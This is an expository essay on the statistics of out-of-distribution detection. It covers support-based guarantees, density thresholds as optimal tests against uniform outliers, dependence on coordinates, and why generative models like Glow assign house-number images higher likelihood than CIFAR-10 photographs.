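If every outlier is more than τ away from all ordinary inputs, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training input and flag the rest. It will detect 100% of outliers, even with a single training input. More samples are needed only to lower the false alarm rate.

Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.1. If we divide the interval into ten pieces of width 0.1 and draw 60 samples, the chance that every piece contains at least one sample is over 98%. In that case, every ordinary input is within 0.1 of a sample, so there are no false alarms.

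In D dimensions, the proof divides the space into up to (2√D · R/τ)ᴰ small cubes, where R is a known upper limit on the distance between any two ordinary inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, with D = 3,072 and τ a tenth of R, this formula gives more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ cubes, and the sample size that guarantees a low false alarm rate is even larger. Photographs surely fill only a small part of this space, so fewer samples might be enough, but the theorem does not give that number.

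Without a limit on R, learning is only non-uniform. Ordinary data might consist of a million clusters that are far apart, and a learner that had seen only a thousand of them would flag the rest as outliers.

### Smooth densities and convex supports

Knowing how smooth a density is can replace the minimum distance. Garov and Chaudhuri require that the density differ by at most C · rᵞ between any two inputs a distance r apart, where C and γ are known constants.

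If this holds for q, which is zero on ordinary inputs, the density of outliers is at most C · rᵞ at a distance r from ordinary data. Few outliers can then be very close to ordinary inputs, so a detector that accepts small cubes containing training inputs will miss few outliers. If it holds for p instead, the density of ordinary data must fall gradually to zero before it reaches any outlier. The detector accepts cubes that contain enough training inputs, and its false alarms come from the thin outer region where p is low. This rules out the narrow gap in the earlier example, because p would have to fall gradually on either side of it.

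The result for smooth p is the most favourable one for the support-based reply, since its only assumption about outliers is that they don't overlap with ordinary data. However, it requires us to know C and γ, which a finite sample can't establish by itself. It also requires ordinary images to have a density over the full pixel space, which they don't if they lie on a lower-dimensional surface.

In the last row of the table, the detector accepts everything in the convex hull of the training inputs, the smallest convex region that contains them. This row assumes that the ordinary inputs form a convex set, which includes every point on the line between any two of its members. A half-and-half blend of two ordinary photographs would therefore have to be an ordinary photograph too. P must also have a density. It would not have one if nearly all ordinary inputs lay on the edge of a disc and a few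 inside it, and the convex hull of any finite sample would then contain almost none of the inputs on the edge.

### Which distance?

Both the minimum distance and smoothness depend on how we measure distance. Shifting a detailed photograph by one pixel can change most of its pixel values, so two nearly identical images may be far apart in pixel space. Many practical detectors therefore measure distances between a network's internal features. But a network can give an outlier the same features as an ordinary image. Supports that are disjoint in pixel space can then overlap in feature space, and a detector that uses only the features can't avoid errors.

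Seleznova and colleagues provide a guarantee for feature spaces that holds for any Q. If the features of ordinary data span only part of the feature space, then an input whose features lie outside that part is outside the support of P, as long as the features vary continuously around the input. For example, if the features of ordinary data all lie on a horizontal plane in three dimensions, the test certifies as an outlier any input whose features lie above or below the plane.

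An input that passes the test may still be an outlier, because its features may lie on the plane but far from any ordinary ones. If ordinary features span the whole space, the test detects nothing. At the other extreme, features that point in one direction for every input in the support and in a perpendicular direction for every other input would reveal all outliers, but constructing them requires knowing the support. (The paper's own best case gives the other inputs features of zero, which the test wouldn't flag, since zero lies in every such subspace.)

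The guarantee also assumes that we know exactly which part of the space ordinary features span. Seleznova and colleagues prove a version for a span estimated from data, but it requires knowing the true span's dimension and a bound on the estimation error. A finite sample provides neither without further assumptions about P.

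## What does a density threshold assume about outliers?

When outliers may overlap with ordinary data, the usual way to build a detector is to estimate p and flag inputs whose density is low. This seems to need no description of outliers. However, the best detector for a known out-distribution flags inputs with a high ratio q(x)/p(x), and low density gives the same order only for some choices of q. The simplest choice is a constant. If q(x) = c throughout a region that contains every possible input, then

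q(x) / p(x) = c / p(x)

and the ratio is high exactly where p is low. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a density threshold is then the best possible test at every false alarm rate. Anyone who uses one gets the optimal detector for outliers that fall uniformly over the input space, whether or not they had such outliers in mind.

For example, let P be the standard Gaussian and let outliers be uniform between −10 and 10. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the density threshold flags everything further than 1.96 from 0. The accepted interval covers 3.92 of the 20 units over which outliers are spread, so the threshold catches about 80% of outliers. Any other set that contains 95% of ordinary inputs is longer in total and misses more outliers. Many people would have picked this detector by instinct in the earlier example with three kinds of Gaussian outlier.

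Statisticians call the accepted interval a minimum-volume set, the smallest region that contains a given share of P. Although this definition doesn't refer to outliers, choosing the smallest region is the same as maximizing the detection rate against uniform outliers. The detector misses a share of these outliers equal to the volume of the accepted region divided by the volume of the whole input space.

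### From Bishop's constant to a reference measure

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, wanted to know when a network's outputs become unreliable because its inputs differ from the training data, and tested his procedure on monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) recounts his argument that if novel inputs are uniformly distributed over a region and never fall outside it, Bayes' rule reduces to a threshold on the training density p.

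To see this, suppose that a share π of inputs are outliers and we flag x when it is more likely to be an outlier than not. We then flag x when πc exceeds (1 − π)p(x), or

p(x) < πc / (1 − π)

In the Gaussian example, c is 1/20. If one input in ten is an outlier, the threshold is 0.0056, and the detector flags everything further than 2.92 from 0. If outliers are instead uniform between −100 and 100, the threshold is ten times lower and the cut-off moves to 3.63, although P is the same. The threshold depends on how common outliers are and how large a region they cover. Neither affects the ranking of inputs, which assumes only that q is constant.

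Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, allow choices other than a constant. A density is always relative to some measure of volume, and they replace that measure with a known distribution μ, the reference distribution. The density h(x) is then the probability of a small region around x under P divided by its probability under μ, and x counts as anomalous when h(x) is at most the threshold ρ.

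Steinwart and colleagues stress that μ and ρ together model the anomalies. They add that many popular algorithms, including Gaussian mixtures, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly take μ to be uniform. Users of these algorithms can choose only ρ.

They also prove that finding the region where h exceeds ρ is an ordinary classification problem. If samples from P get a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and samples from μ get ρ/(1 + ρ), the classifier with the lowest error assigns x to P exactly when h(x) > ρ. So μ serves as the out-distribution, and ρ is the odds that an input is an outlier. If one input in ten is an outlier, ρ is 1/9, which gives the same cut-off of 2.92 in the Gaussian example.

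Naming μ lets us measure a detector's performance. Steinwart and colleagues know of no way to estimate, with guaranteed accuracy and only held-out samples from P, how far a detector's accepted region departs from the right one, and they doubt that such a method can exist. The error in classifying samples as coming from P or μ is easy to estimate, since we can draw as many samples from μ as we like. Their result also justifies the common heuristic of generating artificial anomalies and training a classifier to separate them from the ordinary data. The heuristic finds the right region if the artificial anomalies come from μ and the classifier weights the two samples correctly. With a uniform μ, it works badly in high dimensions, because hardly any artificial points land near the ordinary data, where the boundary has to go.

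### What uniform outliers look like

For CIFAR-10, uniform outliers are images in which each of the 3,072 pixel values is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 255. They look like coloured static and almost never like a photograph of a house number, a face or a printed letter.

Detecting static is easy because probabilities must sum to 1. A model can therefore give at most 2^(7 × 3,072) of the 2^(8 × 3,072) possible images a likelihood of 7 bits per dimension or better, which is one image in 2^3,072. Glow, the flow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained, assigned held-out CIFAR-10 images about 3.5 bits per dimension. Even a much cruder model would separate photographs from static almost perfectly, at nearly any threshold. The optimality guarantee for density thresholds thus applies to outliers that hardly anyone has trouble detecting. House numbers are about as unlike static as photographs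 of animals are, so the guarantee gives no reason to expect that the same threshold will catch them.

Uniformity is sufficient for a density threshold to be optimal, but it isn't necessary. Järve and colleagues derive a weaker condition. The ratio q/p must depend on x only through p(x), so there must be a function g with

q(x) = p(x) · g(p(x))

This means that q is constant along each level set of p. For low density to be the most suspicious, g must also be decreasing, which the equation doesn't require. If P is the standard Gaussian again, any wider Gaussian with the same centre meets both conditions, so a density threshold is optimal against it. Outliers around 3 fail the first condition, because 3 and −3 have the same density under P but very different densities under Q. The narrow Gaussian centred at 0 meets the first condition, but g is increasing, so ranking inputs by low density is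 the worst ranking possible.

A density threshold is therefore optimal for more out-distributions than just the uniform one. Roughly, these are the distributions that are more spread out than P and assign equal density to any inputs that have equal density under P. Assuming such a distribution may well be a sensible default for sensor readings that drift, but it is harder to defend for photographs from another dataset.

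### Density thresholds in feature space

Järve and colleagues suspected that density thresholds fail on images because of the pixel representation, and that they would do better on a network's internal features. They trained a diffusion model on the activations of the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and used the ODE version of the model to compute the log-likelihood of each input's features. They tested this score on the OpenOOD benchmark, which divides outliers into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers are photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two datasets with other classes, and the far ones are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

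The table compares their AUROCs with those of two other scores computed from the same features. Each cell lists the AUROC for near outliers, then for far ones.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density from the diffusion model | 0.873 / 0.917 | 0.762 / 0.794 | 0.522 / 0.638 |
| Density from a single Gaussian | 0.692 / 0.754 | 0.705 / 0.672 | 0.709 / 0.772 |
| Distance to nearby training inputs | 0.906 / 0.930 | 0.802 / 0.824 | 0.816 / 0.932 |

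On CIFAR-10, the density score came close to the best methods in the comparison. It reached 0.933 with house numbers as the outliers, whereas the pixel model of Nalisnick and colleagues gave house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. On ImageNet-200, the density score did little better than guessing on near outliers, and a single Gaussian beat it.

Järve and colleagues suggest that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes or poorly trained. That may be right, but a mismatch between the outliers and the uniform assumption could also lower the score. They did not examine how the outliers' features are distributed, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations. It does show that the same kind of threshold can do much better in one representation than in another.

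### Uniform in which coordinates?

Suppose a machine cuts cubes whose side length x, in centimetres, has density p(x) = 2x between 0 and 1, so larger cubes are more common. An inspector who records side lengths and flags cubes with low density under p will flag the smallest ones.

Another inspector records the area of a face, y = x². When we change coordinates, we divide the density by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one, because the same probability occupies a longer or shorter interval. For areas, that rate is 2x, so the density is 2x/2x = 1 everywhere, and this inspector has no reason to flag one cube before another. A third inspector records volumes, y = x³. The rate is 3x², so the density is 2x/3x² = 2/(3x). It is lowest for the largest cubes, so this inspector flags those. The three inspectors disagree about which cubes to flag even though they all know the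 exact distribution of the same cubes.

They disagree because "uniform" means something different in each set of coordinates. If outliers are uniform in side length, half of them have sides shorter than 0.5 centimetres, but if they are uniform in volume, only one in eight does. The table gives the detection rates of two detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Outliers uniform in | Flag sides below 0.224 | Flag sides above 0.975 |
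|---|---|---|
| side length | 22.4% | 2.5% |
| face area | 5% | 5% |
| volume | 1.1% | 7.4% |

The ratio of two densities doesn't have this problem. If outliers are uniform in side length, then q(x) = 1 and p(x)/q(x) = 2x. In terms of volume, the ordinary density is 2/(3x) and the outlier density is 1/(3x²), so their ratio is still 2x. Switching to volume divides both densities by the same factor, 3x², which cancels. In several dimensions, the factor is the absolute value of the Jacobian determinant, which also appears in the density formula for normalizing flows, and it cancels too. Once an inspector has specified how outliers are distributed, each cube has the same ratio whether it is measured by side length or volume.

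Changing units multiplies every density by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. Nonlinear changes can affect the ranking of images a great deal. One example is scaling pixel values to lie between 0 and 1 and then squaring them, which is close to what display software does when it converts stored values to physical brightness. An image whose values are all around 0.25 gains 1 bit of log-density per dimension, while one whose values are all around 0.75 loses 0.58. This relative shift of almost 1.6 bits per dimension is large compared with the likelihood differences that detectors rely on.

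### Can a change of coordinates produce any ranking?

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) propose the principle that, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it perfectly, a continuous invertible change of representation should not affect the result of anomaly detection. They argue that an image is only one way of recording an object, and being anomalous is a property of the object. Classification meets this standard. If we re-encode every photograph of a cat invertibly, the correct label is still "cat", and a classifier with enough data can learn it from the new encoding.

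Density thresholds violate the principle, as the cubes show. Le Lan and Dinh point out that a change of coordinates can make nearly any distribution uniform. This change, called a Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, replaces the first coordinate of x with its cumulative probability, the share of ordinary inputs with a lower value. It replaces the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. If p is positive over a convex region, the result is uniform on the unit cube. For the side lengths, the rearrangement is the change from x to x². Every input has density 1 in the new coordinates, so a density threshold cannot distinguish between them.

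Järve and colleagues conjecture that one can always transform the space so that outliers become uniform. If q is positive over a convex region, applying the same rearrangement to Q instead of P does this, but it requires knowing q. The density of ordinary data in the new coordinates is p(x)/q(x), so thresholding it is the same as thresholding the likelihood ratio.

Proposition 1 of Le Lan and Dinh goes further. Choose any continuous positive function s(x) that stays above some positive number. There is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at every point x equals s(x). The construction leaves all the coordinates alone except the last, which becomes

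∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, from 0 to x_D

Replacing x with the integral of p(x)/s(x) stretches volume around x by a factor of p(x)/s(x), and dividing p(x) by that factor gives the new density, s(x). With p(x) = 2x and s(x) = 2/(3x), the integral is x³, so the inspector who records volumes is an example of the proposition. For an image, transforming just one of its 3,072 numbers can produce any ranking, including the exact reverse of the original.

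Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't avoid this, because it doesn't fix the density of individual inputs (Proposition 2). In two or more dimensions, if p is positive over a convex region, then for any two points inside that region there is a continuous invertible map that swaps them and leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. For example, many models learn a representation in which ordinary data follow a standard Gaussian. Such a map can swap a point near the centre of that Gaussian with one far out in the tail.

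The proof first maps the data to a uniform distribution. It then rotates the points inside a ball that contains the two chosen ones. The rotation is half a turn at their distance from the centre and decreases to zero at the edge. This swaps the two points and preserves volume, so the distribution stays uniform, as well-mixed coffee does when stirred. Finally, the proof reverses the first map.

Le Lan and Dinh also give a less contrived-looking case, without any warping. They generate 15,625 pixels, nearly all black, with about one in a thousand white and one in ten thousand a particular dark grey. Arranged as a picture, the pixels form a black square with a few white specks, and most people would call the specks anomalous. But the white pixels come from a region of colour space with a thousandth of the volume of the black region, so white and black pixels have the same density, about 0.001,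 while the grey ones have a density of 0.0001. A detector that uses the exact density flags only the dark grey pixels, which a viewer can hardly distinguish from black.

### Should the choice of coordinates matter?

The principle excludes far more than density thresholds. Suppose a method builds its detector from P alone. The map in Proposition 2 leaves P unchanged, so the method must produce the same detector before and after the map. The principle requires that detector to treat every object as it did before, even though two of them have swapped places, so it must flag both of those objects or neither. Since we could have chosen any two points, the detector must flag every input, flag none, or flag each at random with the same probability. In one dimension, flagging the highest and lowest 2.5% of values also satisfies the principle, because a continuous invertible map can only keep the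 order of numbers or reverse it. No comparable rule satisfies it in two dimensions.

A critic could reject the principle for this reason, arguing that the coordinates are part of what we know about the problem. Engineers chose pixel values so that small changes in the numbers look small to a person. No one proposes to detect outliers after scrambling the input space, so the critic would not count failure there against a detector that works well on real images.

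This is a fair defence of particular detectors, and the analogy with classification is imperfect. A classifier can recover from an awkward representation because labelled examples show which inputs belong together, but a detector has no labelled outliers, so more data can't make up for a poor choice of coordinates. But then the coordinates supply the information about outliers that the ordinary data lack, and somebody has to justify them. Le Lan and Dinh observe that people rarely do. Camera makers tune sensor responses for other purposes, dataset builders shrink photographs to convenient sizes, and classifier features come from training on another task.

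Zhang and colleagues raise a different objection. A change of coordinates can't move an input into the support of P, so an input with zero density keeps zero density. If all outliers lie outside the support, the exact density ranks them below every ordinary input in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh exclude this case by assuming that p is positive everywhere, which they justify by the overlap that Gaussian noise creates and by the positive density that deep generative models give to every input. The objection therefore does little to defend detectors used in practice. If a flow gives house numbers a positive density, a change of coordinates can raise that density above those of ordinary images, even if the true density of house numbers is zero.

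The propositions concern continuous inputs. If we treat an image as one of finitely many possible arrays of whole numbers, it has a probability instead of a density, and invertible re-encoding doesn't change that probability. The uniform assumption remains, because ranking by low probability is optimal when every array is equally likely to be an outlier. The ranking now depends on which inputs we count as distinct instead of on the choice of coordinates. Storing pixel values at a coarser resolution merges some images and adds up their probabilities, which can change the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh mention the same issue for text, where probabilities depend on how one splits the text into units.

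### When a wrong model beats the true density

In the example with four inputs, a wrong model of P detected some outliers better than the true probabilities did. Testing whether this happens with images requires data whose true density we know, which rules out real photographs. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a Glow model already trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They treated its samples as the ordinary data and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of them for only 50 epochs. The second model reached 3.67 bits per dimension on held-out samples, compared with 3.45 for the true model, a difference of about 680 bits per image.

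The outliers were photographs of celebrities' faces from the CelebA dataset. Scoring by the true density gave an AUROC of 0.96, and scoring by the inferior model gave 0.98. The inferior model assigned lower likelihoods than the true density to both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for the faces, which improved the separation.

The gain is small and comes from a single pair of distributions, so it isn't evidence that poor training is a good strategy. It is also not very surprising, since the exact density is optimal against uniform outliers, and photographs of faces are not uniformly distributed.

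Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example that can be worked out by hand. Ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, outliers follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The model of ordinary data is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and an adjustable mean m. It fits best at m = 0, where it matches the distribution of ordinary inputs exactly. But detection is best as m goes to minus infinity, even though the fit worsens without limit.

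This is because low density under the model means a large distance from m. When m is far to the left of all the data, ranking inputs by that distance is the same as ranking them by x. That ranking is optimal because the likelihood ratio here, q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2), also increases with x. The true model instead ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so −2 and 2 get the same outlier score.

The model with m = −3 is already almost as good as the infinite limit. The table gives the AUROC of that model and of the true one, including for two other kinds of outlier.

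| Model of ordinary data | Outliers around 2 | Outliers around −2 | Outliers uniform from −10 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, m = 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong, m = −3 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.70 |

The wrong model does slightly better than the correct one against outliers around 2, but far worse than chance against outliers around −2. No model can beat the correct one against uniform outliers. An error in the model therefore has the same effect as a different assumption about outliers, and it helps only if the outliers happen to match that assumption.

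Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with real data. They modeled the features of a ResNet-50 classifier as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each of ImageNet's thousand classes. They gradually replaced the covariance estimated from the data with the identity matrix, which makes each Gaussian equally wide in every direction. As they did so, the fit to ordinary data steadily worsened and detection steadily improved. In another experiment, they trained flows of different sizes on faces and used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The flows with the best likelihoods were not consistently the best detectors.

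Järve and colleagues report the opposite for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where their diffusion model detected outliers better than simpler density estimates did. Both results are possible because a model's average likelihood on ordinary data depends only on P, while its detection rate also depends on where the outliers fall.

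## Why do generative models give unrelated images a higher likelihood?

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues tested density thresholds on several deep generative models and found that the models often gave unrelated images a higher likelihood than images like their training data. Their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits per dimension for held-out CIFAR-10 images but only 2.389 for photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. Over the 3,072 values in each image, this difference makes a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. A second Glow model, trained on the small greyscale pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, needed 2.958 bits per dimension for held-out clothing and 1.833 for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

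The whole histogram of likelihoods was shifted upwards for the outliers, so a few extreme images were not responsible. A model trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than faces. Under a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, house numbers had much higher likelihoods than the ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had modestly higher ones. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods. An older flow called RealNVP, an autoregressive model called PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder all behaved like Glow.

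Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term in the flow's density formula, log |det ∂f/∂x|. House numbers had a slightly lower density of z than photographs but a much higher volume term. Most of the volume term comes from Glow's coupling layers, which leave half of the values unchanged and rescale and shift the other half by amounts that a neural network computes from the first half. Without the rescaling, the volume term is the same for every image, but a Glow built this way still gave house numbers the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference. House numbers had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped either.

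### How the gap depends on variance

To explain the gap, Nalisnick and colleagues assumed that ordinary data and outliers have the same average image x₀, and approximated the model's log-density around x₀ by a quadratic function. This gives

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] − E_P[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)]

where p_θ is the model's density, H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p_θ at x₀, Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of the outliers and the ordinary data, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. If the log-density falls away from x₀ like the sides of a hill, data that vary less stay nearer the top and score higher on average.

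For the Glow with a constant volume term, the right-hand side becomes

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2s²

The three numbers are the amounts by which the variance of CIFAR-10 exceeds that of the house-number images in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. The α's depend on the model's weights, and s² is the variance of z. Since squares can't be negative, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for the house-number images whatever the weights are. It also suggests that fading an image towards mid-grey will raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues did this to both datasets, and the likelihoods rose.

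They call the approximation crude. It uses the variances of individual pixels but ignores how neighbouring pixels vary together, and the average images of the two datasets are only roughly equal. The formula also omits the weights of the neural networks inside the coupling layers, which hold most of the model's parameters, so the prediction would be the same however much the model had learned about animals.

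### Do newer models behave the same way?

Generative models do give unrelated images a higher likelihood on the best-known pair of datasets. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested flows and diffusion models in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Kim and Yoon (2026) tested a residual flow, which is not built from coupling layers, in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. The table gives the AUROC of the plain likelihood as a detector score.

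| Ordinary data / outliers | Flow, Kamkari and colleagues | Diffusion model, Kamkari and colleagues | Flow, Kim and Yoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10 / faces | 0.391 | 0.360 | 0.635 |
| Fashion-MNIST / digits | 0.073 | 0.240 | 0.880 |
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Digits / Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.979 |

In Kim and Yoon's test, the house-number image gets a higher likelihood than the image from the training distribution in about 97 of 100 random pairs. When the datasets switch roles, so that the model is trained on house numbers, the same score separates them almost perfectly.

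The Fashion-MNIST row is less consistent. Kim and Yoon's model mostly ranks clothing above digits. This could be because of the type of flow, or because they enlarged the images and copied the grey values into three colour channels. In either case, the content of the images alone does not determine the ranking.

Li and colleagues report that the Diffusion Transformer, a more recent image generator, also fails to detect outliers when the score is its diffusion loss, the model's average error in removing noise from an image. This loss is closely related to a bound on the likelihood, so the result does not quite test the likelihood itself, but it gives no reason to think that better image generators no longer have the problem.

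This problem appears to be rare in tabular data. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained a simple flow on each of 47 tabular datasets from a standard benchmark and flagged records with low likelihoods. Anomalies tended to get higher likelihoods than normal records on only one dataset, about yeast, where the AUROC was 0.465. The average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods compared.

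They argue that a low AUROC alone does not make the behaviour counterintuitive, because some datasets are hard for every method. Their definition requires that most competing methods beat the likelihood, and that every method that beats it does so by more than a minimum margin. No tabular dataset met this definition. On the yeast data, seven of the 13 competitors did better than the flow, but one of them did so by only 0.0002, and eight had an AUROC below 0.5 themselves. The definition is lenient towards the flow, since a dataset fails it if a single method wins narrowly. But the largest lead of any competitor on any of the 47 datasets was only 0.17, whereas on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, other detectors lead the likelihood by more than 0.8.

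### A correct density can do this too

Nothing has to go wrong with a model for outliers to get higher likelihoods. Zhang and Wischik make the point with the narrow Gaussian that appeared in the earlier example with three kinds of outlier. Let ordinary data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let outliers follow one with mean 0 and a small standard deviation ε, and suppose that the model has learned the ordinary density exactly:

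log p(x) = −½ log 2π − x²/2

The average of x² is 1 for ordinary data and ε² for outliers, so the expected log-densities are

ordinary data: −½ log 2π − ½

outliers: −½ log 2π − ε²/2

The outliers' average log-density is higher by (1 − ε²)/2. (Zhang and Wischik print the constant with the wrong sign, which does not affect the difference.) For ε = 0.1, the average in natural logarithms is −1.419 for the inliers and −0.924 for the outliers, and using low density to detect outliers gives an AUROC of 0.06. The variance formula of Nalisnick and colleagues gives the same difference and is exact here because the log-density of a Gaussian is quadratic.

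In one dimension, the outliers have to be much narrower than the ordinary data for the detector to fail this badly. With ε = 0.9, the AUROC is 0.47, hardly worse than guessing. But if each input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, and the outliers are still only 10% narrower, the average difference in log-density is 3,072 times as large, or about 292. The standard deviation of the log-density grows only with the square root of the dimension, reaching about 39 for ordinary data. Almost every outlier therefore has a higher density than almost every ordinary input, and the AUROC is close to 0.

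In this example, ordinary inputs lie about 55 units from the origin and the outliers about 50. The density is highest at the origin, but no sample of realistic size contains a point near it, because a small ball around the origin has almost no volume in 3,072 dimensions. Zhang and Wischik warn against confusing a lack of samples with a low density. Tests based on the typical set rely on the same observation.

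Kim and colleagues think low dimension is one reason why tables rarely show the effect, since most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. To test this, they compressed images to a smaller number of roughly independent components before training a flow. With CIFAR-100 as the ordinary data and house numbers as outliers, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. With the roles reversed, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. In both cases, more dimensions moved the AUROC further from 0.5, as they do in the Gaussian example, where 30 dimensions give an AUROC of just under 0.3.

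Dimension is probably not the whole reason, since the tables also have different kinds of outliers. In the well-known image examples, the outliers are a whole dataset of simpler pictures. Anomalous records in a table aren't necessarily simpler than ordinary ones. If they are more spread out instead, a density threshold should work well in any number of dimensions.

### A tiny error is enough

Zhang and colleagues instead prefer the explanation that house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution and the models' estimates are wrong. They use a counting example to argue that a model can make this error even if it fits held-out photographs well and never generates a house number.

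Suppose that there are 1,000,000 possible ordinary inputs, all equally likely, and 10,000 possible outliers, none of which P can produce. The true probability of each ordinary input is 10⁻⁶. Now take a model that moves 1% of the probability from the ordinary inputs to the outliers and spreads it evenly. The probabilities are then

each ordinary input: 0.99 / 1,000,000 = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶

each outlier: 0.01 / 10,000 = 1.00 × 10⁻⁶

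Every outlier is now more likely than every ordinary input, so the AUROC of a likelihood threshold drops from 1 to 0. The average log-likelihood of ordinary inputs drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. If there are 100 outliers, moving 0.01% of the probability to them has the same effect on the ranking and lowers the average only to −13.8156.

The example works because there are few outliers. If N_P and N_Q are the numbers of ordinary inputs and outliers, the share of probability that has to move to the outliers is just over N_Q / (N_P + N_Q). Zhang and colleagues think real datasets may also differ in how many possible images they contain, because there are far more possible textured images than smooth ones. At the extreme, the first pixel of a solid-colour image determines all the others, while an image of random noise can be almost anything.

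In the 2018 results, a Glow trained on house numbers needed an average of 2.057 bits per dimension for held-out ones, or about 6,320 bits per image, which suggests that there are at most around 2⁶³²⁰ plausible house-number images. The CIFAR-10 model gave a typical one a probability of about 2⁻⁷³⁴⁰, so all of them together would get only about 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ of the model's probability, although each is 2³³⁰⁰ times as likely as a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. All 16.8 million solid-colour images together would get even less, about 2⁻¹⁷⁸⁵, even if each scored as well as the constant images that Nalisnick and colleagues tried, which needed only 0.589 bits per dimension.

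### Why training and good samples don't prevent it

Maximum likelihood training maximises the log-likelihood a model assigns to ordinary images, and the objective includes no other images. With unlimited data, this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ P_θ), where P_θ is the model's distribution. If the model gets the relative probabilities of ordinary images right but puts a share ε of its probability elsewhere, the divergence is −log(1 − ε), or about ε when ε is small. Misplacing 1% adds about 0.01 to the divergence, and misplacing 2⁻¹⁰²⁰ adds too little to measure. The training objective is the same whether the model spreads the misplaced probability thinly over all images of static or concentrates it on house numbers.

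The divergence heavily penalizes errors in the opposite direction, and is infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that P can produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect maximum likelihood to favour distributions that are too spread out when data are limited, which makes it a poor way to learn where the support ends.

Looking at samples doesn't help either. In the first version of the counting example, one sample in a hundred would be an outlier, which someone might notice. With 100 outliers, it would be one in 10,000, and if the probability is 2⁻¹⁰²⁰, nobody will ever see one. The total probability of a kind of image determines how often the model generates it, while a density threshold applies to the density of each image separately.

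Zhang and colleagues also have some direct evidence that the high likelihoods are avoidable. They cite an experiment in which training explicitly lowered a flow's density on the outliers, and they repeated it with an improved PixelCNN. The models' likelihoods on ordinary images stayed high, so the same architecture can fit the ordinary data about equally well whether it gives the outliers high or low likelihoods. However, the models needed examples of the outliers in training to give them low likelihoods, so this isn't evidence about the true density.

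### Local pixel patterns

The counting example shows that a small error could raise the likelihood of house numbers, but it doesn't explain why the error should fall on house numbers when a model could misplace probability on any of the 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general-purpose transformations of images, neither of which is specific to the training dataset. In most images, for example, a pixel has nearly the same colour as its neighbours. A model that has learned this from photographs of animals can also use it to predict pixels in images of house numbers, and its predictions are more accurate there because those images are smoother.

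A toy model of the differences between neighbouring pixels shows how this leads to a one-way effect. Suppose the differences are independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 10 brightness levels in one dataset and 5 in a smoother one. A model fitted to the first dataset gives the smoother one a higher average log-likelihood than the first, by 0.54 bits per pixel difference. A model fitted to the smoother dataset gives the first a lower average log-likelihood than the smoother one, by 2.16 bits per pixel difference. The earlier narrow Gaussian example works the same way, but with pixel values instead of differences between pixels.

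Kirichenko and colleagues changed the coupling layers to steer the flow towards the content of the images, and detection improved. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar result by another group, which replaced the convolutional layers in Glow, whose units each take input from a small patch of the image, with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the difficult pairs of datasets even though the likelihoods got worse. Such a large effect from changes in architecture would be surprising if high likelihoods for house numbers were simply a property of the true density, so these results are some evidence that the models are wrong. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that fits less well can also detect particular outliers better by luck, as earlier examples showed.

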